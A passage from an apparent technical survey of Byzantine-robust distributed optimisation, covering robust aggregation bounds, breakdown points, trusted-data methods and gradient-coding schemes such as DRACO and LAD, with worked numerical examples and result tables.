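2. For each direction z, agent i evaluates its cost at x + δz and x − δz and reports the single number d[fᵢ(x + δz) − fᵢ(x − δz)]/(2δ).
3. For each direction, the server takes the trimmed mean of the n reported numbers.
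4. The server multiplies each trimmed mean by its direction, averages the p results and uses this average as the gradient for one descent step.
5. It broadcasts the p trimmed means, from which every agent can compute the new x.

Step 2 multiplies by d because a random direction captures only a small part of the gradient. In the digit-recognition test, each message needed 64 numbers for a model with 7,850 parameters, roughly a hundredfold reduction. The agents also avoid backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a neural network, and this can cut memory use by up to a factor of 12.

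Neto and colleagues compared the methods' test accuracy under attack, choosing for each method the attack that damaged it most.

| Share of faulty agents | Krum | Trimmed mean | CYBER-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 69.2% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 10.2% | 74.8% | 80.8% |
| 37.5% | 6.9% | 36.0% | 60.3% |

They suggest that random directions leave the faulty agents fewer ways to distort the result. The method still performs worse when the agents' data differ. In a test that fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large to classify questions by topic, accuracy under attack was 92.1% when all agents had similar data and 78.2% when each had its own set of labels. Without faulty agents, it was above 95% in both cases.

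The 2025 version, *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, works with any robust rule, allows mixing and lets agents take several steps between reports. It applies the rule to the lists of p numbers rather than to gradients rebuilt from them, so the server can send the result as p numbers. For example, if the directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), ignoring their lengths, and three agents report (2, 0), (0, −1) and (4, −4), the rebuilt gradients are (2, 2, 0), (0, −1, −1) and (4, 0, −4). Their coordinate-wise median is (2, 0, −1), which is not a combination of the two directions, so the server would have to send all its entries. The median of the reports is (2, −1), which represents the vector (2, 1, −1) and takes only two numbers to send.

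This shortcut is sound if the short lists preserve the distances between gradients, as random projections approximately do when p is large enough. One of the convergence theorems requires p to be proportional to d, which would cancel the saving. Another assumes that the cost functions have bounded slopes and requires p to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents and rounds. For 30 honest agents, 1,000 rounds and a 5% risk of failure, it still requires about 900 directions. The experiments used 64 directions for digits and one for the language model, so the theory does not explain their success.

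In the digit test, 10 of 40 agents were faulty. Accuracy without attacks was 91.0%, and the table gives the accuracy under the worst attack on each method.

| Rule | With full gradients | With CYBER-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 41.7% | 69.9% |
| Krum | 23.9% | 34.7% |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| Mixing, then Krum | 50.0% | 56.9% |

CYBER-0's large advantage with the trimmed mean almost disappears when both methods use mixing, partly because the versions with mixing also faced attacks designed to defeat mixing. But mixing also lowered CYBER-0's accuracy with the trimmed mean from 71.2% to 59.2% under an ordinary attack, in which the faulty agents reversed the signs of their reports. Evidently, a worst-case bound of optimal order does not guarantee better results under every attack.

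With three of 12 agents faulty, the worst attack lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 92.9% to 91.6% on sentiment, from 94.7% to 87.7% on question topics and from 84.3% to 76.1% on logical inference. Communication fell by up to seven orders of magnitude.

### Robust aggregation as an inexact gradient

Each new robust method used to need its own convergence proof. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, avoid this by treating the robust rule as a gradient measurement with a known accuracy. They assume that the variance of the honest gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇F‖², so that honest agents may differ more where F is steep. The robustness guarantee then gives

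‖R − ∇F‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖∇F‖².

The first part of the error is absolute and the second is relative to the true gradient. Mathematicians have studied descent with such errors for years, and their theorems now apply without any mention of faulty agents. If κB² is below 1 and F has curvature of at least c, the excess cost shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches at most

κG² / [c(1 − κB²)].

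When the honest agents share a best point, G can be zero and the limit disappears. In the earlier map example, three people had the cost (x₁ − 3)² and three had (x₂ − 4)². If one of the six is faulty, the other five have G = 0 and B² = 1.5, so gradient descent with any rule whose κ is below 2/3 finds the point (3, 4) exactly.

This approach also allows accelerated methods. Plain gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to H/c, but accelerated methods need only about √(H/c), or a tenth as many when H/c is 100. Accelerated methods reuse earlier steps, which makes them more sensitive to errors in the gradient. Gaucher and colleagues prove that acceleration works, with the same order of final error as plain descent, if the relative error κB² is below the order of 1/√(H/c). Earlier proofs required 1/(H/c) or less.

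The weaker requirement still limits the number of faulty agents. In the worst case, B² is as large as H/c. For H/c = 100, ignoring constant factors, plain descent tolerates a faulty share of about 1%, the new accelerated method about 0.1%, and the best earlier accelerated methods with a relative error about 0.01%. Plain descent is therefore the better choice for a group that expects many faults, even though it is slower.

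Another method saves rounds without this loss, but the server needs a trustworthy approximation of F, for example one built from a small data set of its own. The server does most of the minimising on the approximation and uses the agents' gradients only to correct it. The number of rounds then depends on how much the curvatures of F and the approximation differ, rather than on H. In tests on handwritten digits, this method was faster than plain descent and about equally robust. The accelerated methods were also faster, but it took fewer faulty agents to make them fail.

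### Steps of fixed length

The bounds above assume that the gradient of F changes at a limited rate H. For some functions, including F(x) = ‖x‖⁴, no such limit exists, because the gradient changes faster the larger it gets. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, handle these functions by fixing the length of each step. Honest agents send momentum averages, the server combines them with a robust rule to get a vector m, and x moves by

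x ← x − η m/‖m‖.

The update uses only the direction of m, so neither a steep region nor a faulty agent can cause a huge jump. The smallest expected gradient length over k rounds falls towards a limit of 4κG at a rate of k^(−1/4), where κ is now defined using distances instead of squared distances. This limit depends on heterogeneity but not on the noise.

Bolatov and colleagues tested the method with 20 agents, three of them faulty, and applied mixing before every rule. They sorted handwritten digits by label before dividing them among the agents, so each agent had only a few kinds of digit. When the faulty agents reversed their gradients, the method reached about 86% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for ordinary momentum with decreasing steps and 76.5–78.8% with constant steps. Under two other attacks, all three versions reached 88–96%, and none was clearly better.

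They also trained a small GPT-style language model, with about 400,000 parameters, to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Perplexity, roughly the number of characters the model is choosing between, fell from above 60 to between 10 and 12 for all methods. The fixed-length steps gave the best or nearly the best result in most cases. This shows that robust training can work for language, though this model was far smaller than the ones companies now train.

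### Agents that report too often

When agents report at their own pace, a faulty agent can gain influence just by sending many reports. Centred clipping can handle reports one at a time, because each report's contribution depends only on that report, the anchor and the limit τ, whereas most robust rules need a full set of reports to find the middle. Otsuka and colleagues use centred clipping in Throttle, a method in which the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives. An agent's first gradient in a round has weight 1/n, and later ones have weights 1/s, 1/s² and so on, where s > 1. An agent's total weight in a round therefore stays below 1/n + 1/(s − 1), however many reports it sends. The round ends when every agent has reported once.

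In tests with five faulty agents out of 25, Throttle stayed accurate when the faulty agents flooded the server with reports, an attack that severely harmed several earlier methods. It reached only about 60% accuracy under one attack that hides in the noise, while two methods with momentum reached 94% and 96%. Otsuka and colleagues expect momentum to narrow the gap, but averaging gradients that agents computed at different, outdated points is difficult even when every agent is honest.

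## Limits on what an honest majority can guarantee

A better aggregation rule can reduce the errors described in the previous section, but only up to a point, because different situations can produce identical reports and no rule can give the right answer in all of them.

### Two halves that could swap roles

Suppose ten agents must choose a point x on a line. Five report the loss x², the other five report (x − 100)², and up to five agents may be faulty. The right answer is 0 if the first group is honest and 100 if the second group is. The reports are the same in both cases, so a deterministic method gives the same output and misses one of the answers by at least 50. The 100 could be any number, so no finite error bound holds. Choosing between 0 and 100 by a coin toss gives the wrong answer half the time.

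If more than half the agents are faulty, a group of them equal in number to the honest agents can create the same tie, and the remaining faulty agents can send anything. Any method that relies only on the agents' reports therefore needs an honest majority, n > 2q.

An honest majority rules out this particular tie because any two possible honest groups of n − q agents then share at least n − 2q > 0 members. These members are honest under both explanations, so both explanations must fit their reports. But a majority is not enough, because the shared members' cost functions may contain almost no information about the answer.

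### How honest gradients differ

The protection the shared members give depends on how different honest agents can be. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) describe this difference in *Robust Distributed Learning* with the numbers G and B from the previous section. Honest agents satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if the variance of their gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇F(x)‖² at every x, where F is the average of the honest costs.

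The constant part, G², is the variance that the agents' gradients may have at the minimum of F, where ∇F is zero. It allows for agents whose costs are lowest at different points. For example, if two agents have the costs x² and (x − 2)², their slopes are each 2 away from the mean slope at every x, so the variance is always 4, and G = 2 and B = 0 are enough.

The B term is needed when some costs are more curved than others. In a least-squares example from Allouah and colleagues, two honest agents have slopes x and 0. The variance of these slopes is x²/4, which exceeds any constant G² when x is large enough. The slope of F is x/2, so setting G = 0 and B = 1 gives a bound of exactly x²/4. Earlier theories that used only G therefore did not apply to ordinary regression.

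For convex costs, it is always enough to take G² as twice the average squared length of the honest gradients at the best point of F, and

B² = 2H/c − 1,

where H is the fastest rate at which any honest gradient can change and c is the smallest curvature of F. These values may be larger than necessary.

### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved that if G is above zero and

q/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²),

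no method can guarantee any finite error for all costs that satisfy the dissimilarity condition. This share of faulty agents is the breakdown point. It is one half when B = 0, one third when B = 1 and one sixth when B = 2. With the formula for convex costs it becomes 1/(1 + 2H/c), the same limit that Liu and colleagues need for their dropping filter.

Below the breakdown point, some error is still unavoidable. In the worst case, the value of F at the output exceeds its minimum by at least

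(G²/8c) × q/(n − (2 + B²)q).

The table gives the second factor for ten agents.

| B | Breakdown point | 1 faulty | 2 faulty | 3 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0.25 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Liu and colleagues prefer to measure error as distance from the best point. Multiplying every cost by ten also multiplies the excess cost by ten, but it doesn't move the best point.

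The proof uses three groups of agents with quadratic costs. One group of q agents reports (α/2)‖x − z‖², another q agents report (α/2)‖x‖², and the remaining n − 2q agents report ‖x‖²/(2K), which is nearly flat when K is large.

The smallest case has three agents, one of them faulty, which is exactly the breakdown point for B = 1:

- Agent 1 reports (x − z)².
- Agent 2 reports sx², where s is a small positive number.
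- Agent 3 reports x².

If agent 3 is faulty, the honest agents' best point is z/(1 + s), which is close to z. If agent 1 is faulty, their best point is 0. Agent 2 is honest in both cases, but its cost function is too flat to affect the result much, so choosing between 0 and z means choosing whether to trust agent 3 or agent 1.

The honest costs must also satisfy the dissimilarity condition in both cases. For two honest agents with slopes g and h, and B = 1, the condition simplifies to −gh ≤ G². For agents 1 and 2, the left side is largest halfway between 0 and z, where it equals sz². For agents 2 and 3, it is never positive. With G = 1, the condition therefore allows any s up to 1/z². If z = 10 and s = 0.01, the two possible best points are 9.9 apart. If z = 100 and s = 0.0001, they are almost 100 apart. Since z can be arbitrarily large, the error is unbounded even though two of the three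 agents are honest.

A smaller B prevents this by limiting how much the curvatures can differ. With B = 1/2 and G = 1, z is at most about 1.15 for any choice of s.

### How close robust descent comes

Gradient descent with a robust rule nearly reaches these limits. Let κ be the rule's robustness coefficient, as defined in the previous section, and suppose κB² is below 1. With exact local gradients and a step size of 1/H, the average of ‖∇F‖² over T rounds is at most

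[κG² + 2H(F(start) − min F)/T] / (1 − κB²).

For the smallest possible coefficient, κ = q/(n − 2q), the requirement κB² < 1 is the same as q/n < 1/(2 + B²). The lasting error is then G² × q/(n − (2 + B²)q), which matches the unavoidable error apart from a constant factor.

Allouah and colleagues know of no rule with exactly this coefficient. Rules that start with nearest-neighbour mixing have a coefficient of the same order, so their error is of the best possible order. However, their guarantee holds only up to a smaller share of faulty agents. The factor 1 − κB² also slows convergence. If κB² is 0.9, the bound takes ten times as many rounds to shrink as it would with κB² near zero. It was an open question in 2023 whether a different method could avoid this slowdown.

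Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, proved matching lower bounds for descent with rules of a given κ. A lasting error of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is unavoidable, with or without momentum. Without momentum, noise of variance σ² in the agents' gradients makes a further error of order κσ²/(1 − κB²) unavoidable.

Allouah and colleagues also looked for a breakdown point in practice. They trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest agents, each with images of only one digit. Between one and nine faulty agents reversed the signs of their gradients. The server applied mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four versions consistently failed to converge once more than a quarter of the agents were faulty.

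The old limit of one half could not explain this. A breakdown point of one quarter would correspond to B² = 2, but the experiment does not show that this lower limit was the cause. It tested one attack and four rules that share the same mixing step, so another method might have tolerated more faults.

In a second test, 20 honest agents each held one data point for a regression problem. As the number of faulty agents grew, the measured error followed roughly the same curve as the theoretical bound. But when more than a quarter of the agents were faulty, the bound was larger than the loss at the start of training, so it did not guarantee that training would reduce the loss.

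### Error from finite data

Even honest agents that draw their data from the same source disagree slightly, because each has only N data points.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved a limit for this situation. For strongly convex problems, no method can guarantee an error in the model's parameters below the order of

(1/√N) × (q/n + 1/√n).

The factor 1/√N is the typical error of one agent working alone. The term 1/√n is the fraction of that error that remains after averaging over n agents, even if none are faulty. The term q/n is the bias that the faulty agents can cause.

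If 10 of 100 agents are faulty, both terms in brackets are 0.1. With 10,000 agents and the same faulty share, the averaging term falls to 0.01 but the bias term stays at 0.1, so adding even more agents would hardly help. Giving every agent four times as much data halves the whole error.

The bias term comes from another pair of explanations that fit the same reports. Suppose that very many agents each report an estimate with normal noise of standard deviation s, and a tenth of them are faulty. If two possible true values differ by 0.28s, the honest reports have such similar distributions in the two cases that the faulty agents can make the overall distributions identical. Any estimate is then off by at least 0.14s for one of the two values. The median is never off by more than that, so no rule has a smaller worst-case bias than the median here.

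Yin and colleagues proved that gradient descent with the trimmed mean achieves the optimal order of error. Using the median instead adds an error of order 1/N, because the median of skewed data differs from the mean. This error does not matter if each agent has at least about as many data points as there are agents.

The limit is higher under weaker assumptions about the data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives a lower bound of order

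√(q/(nN) + d/(nN))

for d unknowns. The faulty share now enters through its square root, so if 1% of the agents are faulty, the bias term is of order 0.1/√N instead of 0.01/√N. In 2022 it was still an open problem whether an efficient method could reach the best statistical error and the best breakdown point together.

More data removes this kind of error but not the error from G. With unlimited data, each agent can determine its own cost function exactly, but these functions still differ between agents.

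However, more data can sometimes reduce B. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) derive the differences between honest gradients from a regression model, instead of assuming a bound on them, in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*. In linear regression, the part that grows with ‖∇F‖² comes only from sampling error and shrinks as 1/N, where N is now the number of fresh samples per agent in each round. With enough samples, a rule with any fixed κ works for every faulty share below one half. The remaining error is roughly κ times the average squared difference between the honest agents' true parameters.

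This result depends on the assumption that all honest agents' inputs have the same covariance, which gives their expected cost functions the same curvature. The assumption excludes the three-agent example, where differences in curvature pushed the breakdown point below one half.

### Why a known matrix makes exact recovery possible

These limits seem to conflict with the exact recovery that Roy and colleagues proved for agents who measure very different things. For example, using the four-agent matrix from the decoding section, we can give each agent the cost (yᵢ − Aᵢx)², with no noise. All honest costs are then lowest at the true x, so G can be as close to zero as we like. Whichever agent is faulty, the other three have B² = 2. The breakdown point is therefore one quarter, which is exactly the fraction of agents that are faulty. Yet ℓ1 decoding recovers both unknowns without error.

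Both results hold because they cover different sets of possible costs. Allouah and colleagues' theorem concerns methods that must work for every set of costs with a given G and B. As Gaucher and colleagues put it, such a method cannot distinguish faulty agents from honest ones with outlying costs. The decoder has an easier task because it can use A to determine how honest readings should differ.

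Knowing that the costs satisfy 2q-redundancy similarly narrows the possibilities. In both cases, the guarantee is only as reliable as the prior knowledge.

### What all explanations agree on

Each impossibility proof so far shows that the same reports can have two explanations that call for different answers. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026) presents a general condition of this kind, called viability.

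In this setting, n agents each observe a random sequence and send it to a decoder, which may have observations of its own. Up to q agents may send something else. The decoder knows the joint distribution of the true observations and wants to compute some function of them. An explanation of the data consists of a set of at most q faulty agents and the true observations they could have replaced. The function is viable if, whenever no single agent is faulty in every explanation of the same data, all of those explanations give the function the same value.

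The exception exists because the decoder may name a faulty agent instead of computing the function. If agent 3 is faulty in every explanation, the decoder can safely name it, remove it and start again with n − 1 agents and at most q − 1 faults. Cai and colleagues describe a theorem that the decoder can always either compute the function or name a faulty agent, with an error that vanishes as the sequences get longer, if and only if the function is viable.

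Suppose two agents observe the same series of fair coin tosses and one of them may be faulty. If their reports differ, either could be lying, so the decoder cannot tell which report is true. Now suppose the decoder also has its own view of each toss, which is right 90% of the time. An honest agent's reports match this view in 90% of tosses. If a faulty agent changes a tenth of its reports at random, they match in only 82%, and over a long series the decoder can tell which agent is faulty. The faulty agent cannot avoid this by choosing its changes carefully, because it does not know where the decoder's view is wrong.

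The theorem requires observations with finitely many possible values and a known distribution, so it does not apply directly to gradients, though the underlying reasoning still does. In the earlier five-agent example of partial recovery, v₁ had the same value in every explanation, but v₂ did not. In the example of four people on a road, the possible best meeting points ranged from 1 to 4, so a server could reliably report that range but not any single point in it.

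### Information from outside the reports

The coin example has no honest majority among the agents, since one of the two may be faulty. The decoder succeeds because it has information that the agents do not control. Several methods use such information to tolerate faults in half or more of the agents.

One approach is to return a short list that contains at least one good answer. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) develops such *list-decodable* methods for data with an untrusted majority. For the ten agents at the start of this section, the list would be 0 and 100. With a small amount of trusted data, one can then pick the right entry, which the paper calls the semi-verified model. One trusted agent whose best point is 98 would be enough to pick 100.

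The trusted data are used only to choose between a few candidates, so there can be far fewer trusted points than unknowns. But the chosen answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only lists of rough estimates, so their final answers were rough too.

Alternatively, the server can use trusted data in every round. In *Bant* (2025), the server scores the agents with a trial function, which measures the model's loss on a small data set that the server holds. Suppose F(x) = x² and the group is at x = 1, where two honest agents report a slope of 2 and three faulty agents report −2. The median of these reports is −2. A server whose trial function is also x² can calculate that a step based on −2 would increase the loss, and ignore those reports.

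This works only if the server's data resemble everyone else's. If the trial function were (x − 0.3)² instead, then between x = 0 and x = 0.3 an honest report would move x towards 0, which would lower F but raise the trial function. The server would therefore reject honest reports in that range and might accept false ones. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods of this kind from their analysis because a server often has no clean data set.

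Physical evidence about the agents can also substitute for an honest majority. *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2022) considers robots and similar devices that communicate by radio. The strength and direction of a signal may reveal that a device is not where it claims to be. In each round, an agent gets a number between 0 and 1 for each neighbour, called a trust observation. Single observations can be wrong, but they average above 0.5 for honest neighbours and below 0.5 for malicious ones.

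An agent can therefore learn which neighbours to trust by averaging its observations of each one. If observations of an honest neighbour average 0.6 in the long run, the chance that the average so far is below 0.5 is at most 14% after 100 observations and 0.005% after 500. These chances shrink so fast that, with probability 1, each honest agent misjudges its neighbours only finitely many times. After its last mistake, it ignores the malicious neighbours and follows the ordinary method for honest agents. The group can recover from any early damage because the step sizes, although they shrink, have an infinite sum.

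Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest agents then reach the exact minimum of their total cost, even if most agents are malicious. The honest agents' cost functions may differ, since the method doesn't use gradients to decide which agents to trust. The proof requires strongly convex cost functions, a bounded region for x, and a network in which the honest agents stay connected when the malicious ones are removed.

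The guarantee also requires that the trust observations be informative and independent over time. If a wall distorts the signal between two honest robots in the same way every round, for example, the observations are not independent, and more of them only repeat the same mistake. The paper discusses weaker forms of this assumption, but the observations must still indicate correctly, on average, whether a device is honest. A malicious device that learned to imitate an honest device's signal would pass every check, and its neighbours would trust it more with each round.

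## Repeating the same gradient computation on several agents

The errors in the previous section arise because honest agents may send different gradients, so a false report can look like an unusual honest one. In a data centre, a server can avoid this by giving the same data to several agents. Their honest reports should then be identical, and any difference proves that at least one agent is faulty.

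The target also becomes simpler because it does not depend on which agents are honest, since the data belong to the server. The server splits the data into p pieces, and F is the total cost on all of them. If gⱼ is the gradient of the cost on piece j, then ∇F = g₁ + … + g_p.

### From missing reports to false ones

Engineers first repeated gradient computations to cope with slow agents, a technique called gradient coding. Copies of the data let the server replace the gradients that slow agents fail to deliver, but every agent then has to evaluate several gradients per step (Su and Li, *Pipelined Gradient Coding*, 2026). One such scheme, *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (2026), recovers the exact gradient when a limited number of agents do not respond.

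Jain, Maßny and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding for General Data Assignments*, use an example with three agents and three pieces, in which two agents hold each piece:

- Agent 1 sends g₁/2 + g₂.
- Agent 2 sends g₂ − g₃.
- Agent 3 sends g₁/2 + g₃.

The server can find the total from any two messages, so it never has to wait for the slowest agent. It can add messages 1 and 3, subtract message 2 from twice message 1, or add message 2 to twice message 3.

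A false message does more harm than a missing one. Let the three gradients be 2, 3 and 4, so the correct messages are 4, −1 and 5 and the total is 9. If agent 3 sends 6 instead of 5, agents 1 and 2 give a total of 9, agents 1 and 3 give 10, and agents 2 and 3 give 11. The server can detect an error because the totals disagree, but it can't identify the faulty agent, since each total would be correct if the omitted agent were the faulty one.

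### Why a vote needs 2q + 1 copies

If the server can't compute any gradients itself, 2q copies of a piece are too few, because if they split evenly between two values, the server can't tell which half is faulty. With 2q + 1 copies, at least q + 1 honest agents report the same value, and no false value can get more than q votes. Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025) point out in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* that q or fewer copies may all go to faulty agents, so the server may not detect an error.

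*DRACO* (2018) reaches the limit of 2q + 1 without making agents send a separate gradient for every piece. In its simpler version, the server divides the agents into groups of 2q + 1 and gives all members of a group the same pieces. Each agent sends one vector, the sum of its gradients. The server takes a majority vote within each group and adds up the winning vectors. To tolerate two faulty agents among 15, the server would form three groups of five, and each agent would do five times its usual share of the work.

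The other version places the agents in a ring. Each agent computes 2q + 1 neighbouring pieces and sends a weighted sum of them, and the server decodes all the messages together. The designer chooses the weights so that the n correct messages depend on only n − 2q unknown vectors. This is the linear decoding problem from earlier, with d = n − 2q. The limit of (n − d)/2 false reports is then q, and the weights in *DRACO* achieve it.

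### Finding the disputed piece by questions

If the server can compute a few gradients itself, assigning each computation to q + 1 agents is enough. At least one of those agents is honest, so a false total always causes a disagreement, which the server can settle by checking a single piece of the total.

*Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) shows how to find the piece on which two agents disagree. For example, suppose one of the two agents is faulty and the four pieces have gradients g₁ = 1, g₂ = 2, g₃ = 3 and g₄ = 4. The honest agent reports a total of 10 and the faulty one reports 2. The server asks both for g₁ + g₂, and both answer 3, so they must disagree about g₃ + g₄. By subtraction, the honest agent's value for that sum is 7 and the faulty agent's is −1. The server then asks both for g₃, and both answer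 3, so g₄ is either 4 or −4. The server computes g₄ itself, gets 4, and so identifies the faulty agent.

A faulty agent can't escape detection by changing its answers. When two agents report different sums, their values for at least one half of the sum must also differ, because the server calculates the second half by subtracting the first from the total. Each question halves the number of suspect pieces, so 10,000 pieces take at most 14 questions. The questions are also short, because even if the gradient has a million entries, the server picks one entry in which the totals differ and asks only about that entry.

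### Two faulty agents, worked by hand

With q = 2 and three copies, only one of the three agents is honest. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) describes this case as a game with eight hidden numbers. Suppose the numbers are 1 to 8, which total 36. Agent 3 is honest, agent 1 claims that g₆ is 16, and agent 2 claims that g₃ is 0.

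1. The server asks all three agents for the total and for the sum of the first four pieces. The totals are 46, 33 and 36, and the half-sums are 10, 7 and 10. This takes six questions.
2. It compares agents 1 and 3, who disagree about the second half. Their answers for g₅ + g₆ are 21 and 11, and both give 5 for g₅. This takes four questions. The server computes g₆ = 6 and eliminates agent 1.
3. It compares agents 2 and 3, who disagree about the first half. Both give 3 for g₁ + g₂, but their answers for g₃ are 0 and 3. This takes four more questions. The server computes g₃ = 3 and eliminates agent 2.

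So agent 3's total of 36 is correct. The server has asked 14 questions and computed two pieces itself. Asking every agent about every piece would have taken 24 questions.

One local computation would not have been enough. If the server had computed only g₆, agents 2 and 3 would still disagree about g₃, and either could be the second faulty agent. Computing only g₃ would have left the same problem with g₆.

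A fourth copy changes this because there are now two honest agents, and they always report the same gradient. The server can reject any answer that only one agent gives, so the two faulty agents have to report the same wrong gradient. The server can then identify both with one local computation. With five copies, the honest agents are in the majority, so the server only has to count votes.

Hofmeister and colleagues also reduce the traffic by having one agent propose each partial sum and its opponent accept or reject it with a single bit. For eight pieces and 16-bit numbers, their formulas give the following worst cases. The last column is their lower bound for any scheme that uses as few local computations.

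| Copies of each piece | Pieces the server computes | Extra bits the agents send | Lower bound on extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 103 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 53 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The trade-off in general

Suppose the server uses q + u copies, so that every piece has at least u honest agents. Hofmeister and colleagues prove that, when all members of a group hold the same pieces, the server may have to compute

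⌊q/u⌋

pieces itself, where the brackets mean rounding down, and that their scheme never needs more. The proof generalises the example above. The faulty agents split into teams of u, and each team disputes a different piece. As long as the server has not computed one of these pieces, the team that disputes it may be honest, and the correct total depends on whether it is.

The bound on communication comes from the same attack. The server must be able to identify from the agents' answers exactly which pieces are in dispute, so the answers must contain at least log₂ N bits, where N is the number of ways to choose ⌊q/u⌋ pieces from a group's share of the data.

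With 10 faulty agents, one group, 10,000 pieces and a gradient with a million 16-bit entries, *DRACO* needs 21 agents and the interactive scheme needs 11. Each agent's first message takes 2 megabytes. The questions add about 300 bytes in total, so the interactive scheme uses 48% less communication than *DRACO*. Each agent computes 10,000 pieces, and the server computes at most 10.

A less obvious drawback is delay, since the formula for the number of message rounds gives up to 290 here for a single descent step. If the same agents stay faulty, the server can exclude each one after exposing it and so incurs this delay only once, but if the faulty set changes, the delay may recur at every step.

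Neighbouring agents in a ring share only some of their pieces, so Jain and colleagues compare the totals of groups of agents rather than those of single agents. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 3 give a total of 10, and agents 2 and 3 give 11. Suppose agent 3's error is in its g₁ part. The server asks for only the parts of each message that contain g₁ and g₂. The two groups then give 6 and 7 for g₁ + g₂, but both give 3 for g₂, so their values for g₁ differ. Only agent 3 holds g₁ in the second group, so that group's value of 4 comes from agent 3 alone. The server computes g₁ itself, gets 2 instead of 4, and eliminates agent 3.

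This method works for any arrangement that copies each piece the same number of times, but it may need q + 1 − u local computations. With q = 10 and u = 5, that is six computations instead of two.

Rajesh and colleagues show that a ring can also reduce the number of local computations the server needs. If each agent reports every piece separately, the server can check individual pieces, and faulty agents can disrupt only the pieces they share. With as many pieces as agents, 10 faulty agents and 11 copies of each piece, the server needs at most six local computations instead of 10. This requires much longer messages, although they also describe a version that communicates less.

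### Accepting a smaller error instead of none

*DRACO* and the interactive schemes recover the exact gradient. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) argues that exact recovery requires very high redundancy, which burdens the agents' processors and storage, and suggests that an approximate gradient may be enough for training. Rajput, Wang and colleagues had already combined repeated computation with robust averages in *DETOX*.

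Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, develop this compromise in a method called LAD. There are as many pieces as agents, and every agent stores all the data. One round goes as follows:

1. The server shuffles the pieces into a random ring and gives each agent a random starting place.
2. Each honest agent computes the gradients of L neighbouring pieces and sends their average.
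3. The server combines the n messages with a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, and takes a descent step.

The repetition makes honest messages more alike. If the gradients of single pieces have variance β², the variance of an honest message is at most

β² (n − L) / (L(n − 1)).

With 100 agents, L = 10 reduces the variance by a factor of 11, and L = 20 by a factor of about 25. Unlike bucketing, this does not raise the share of false messages, because each agent averages only its own computations.

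The average squared length of the gradient falls towards a lasting error as the number of rounds grows. For large n, the bound on this error is of order

β² √(κ n(n − L) / (L q(n − q))),

where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. Li, Allouah and colleagues compare it with a bound of order β²κ for the robust rule alone. For 100 agents, 35 of them faulty, and κ = 1.5, their bound is lower from L = 3 onwards. Both bounds leave out constant factors, so the exact crossover means little.

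The error is zero only at L = n, when every honest agent computes the whole gradient and all honest messages are equal. The group then gains nothing from dividing the work, and *DRACO* would give the same exact result with less computation.

A variant, Com-LAD, also compresses the messages. An agent might send 30 of 100 entries, chosen at random, and multiply them by 100/30 so that the message equals the agent's gradient on average. Compression leaves an error even at L = n, because two honest agents with the same gradient may send different entries.

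### A test with 100 agents

Li, Allouah and colleagues tested LAD on a regression problem with 100 unknowns and 100 data points, with one point in each piece of data. Twenty of the 100 agents multiplied their messages by −2. *DRACO* performed best, with each agent computing 41 gradients per round. LAD with L = 20 performed almost as well with about half the computation. LAD's advantage over robust rules without repetition was larger when the data differed more.

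With 30 faulty agents, L = 3 and messages cut to 30 entries, Com-LAD did best when the server applied nearest-neighbour mixing before the trimmed mean. With the trimmed mean alone, it was slightly worse than an existing method that filters compressed gradients by length and doesn't repeat gradient computations across agents.

These results come from one regression problem and one simple attack. The trimming parameter was 0.1, which is less than the share of faulty agents in either test, so the trimmed mean may have left in more false values than its guarantee allows.

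The table compares the work for 100 agents, 20 of them faulty, and 100 pieces.

| Method | Pieces per agent | Pieces the server may compute | Lasting error from differences in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule alone | 1 | 0 | yes |
| LAD with L = 20 | 20 | 0 | yes, but smaller |
| Interactive checking (Jain and colleagues) | 21 | 20 | none |
| *DRACO* | 41 | 0 | none |

Interactive checking takes hardly more work from the agents than LAD with L = 20 and gives an exact result. But the server may have to do a fifth of one full gradient computation, and the search may delay the step. Smaller pieces would reduce the server's work but add a few questions. LAD suits a server that can't compute gradients or has to act immediately.

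The interactive schemes can work even when most of the agents are faulty, as in the example with two faulty agents out of three, because the server does some computations itself and doesn't rely only on the agents' reports.

### When the server can repeat a computation

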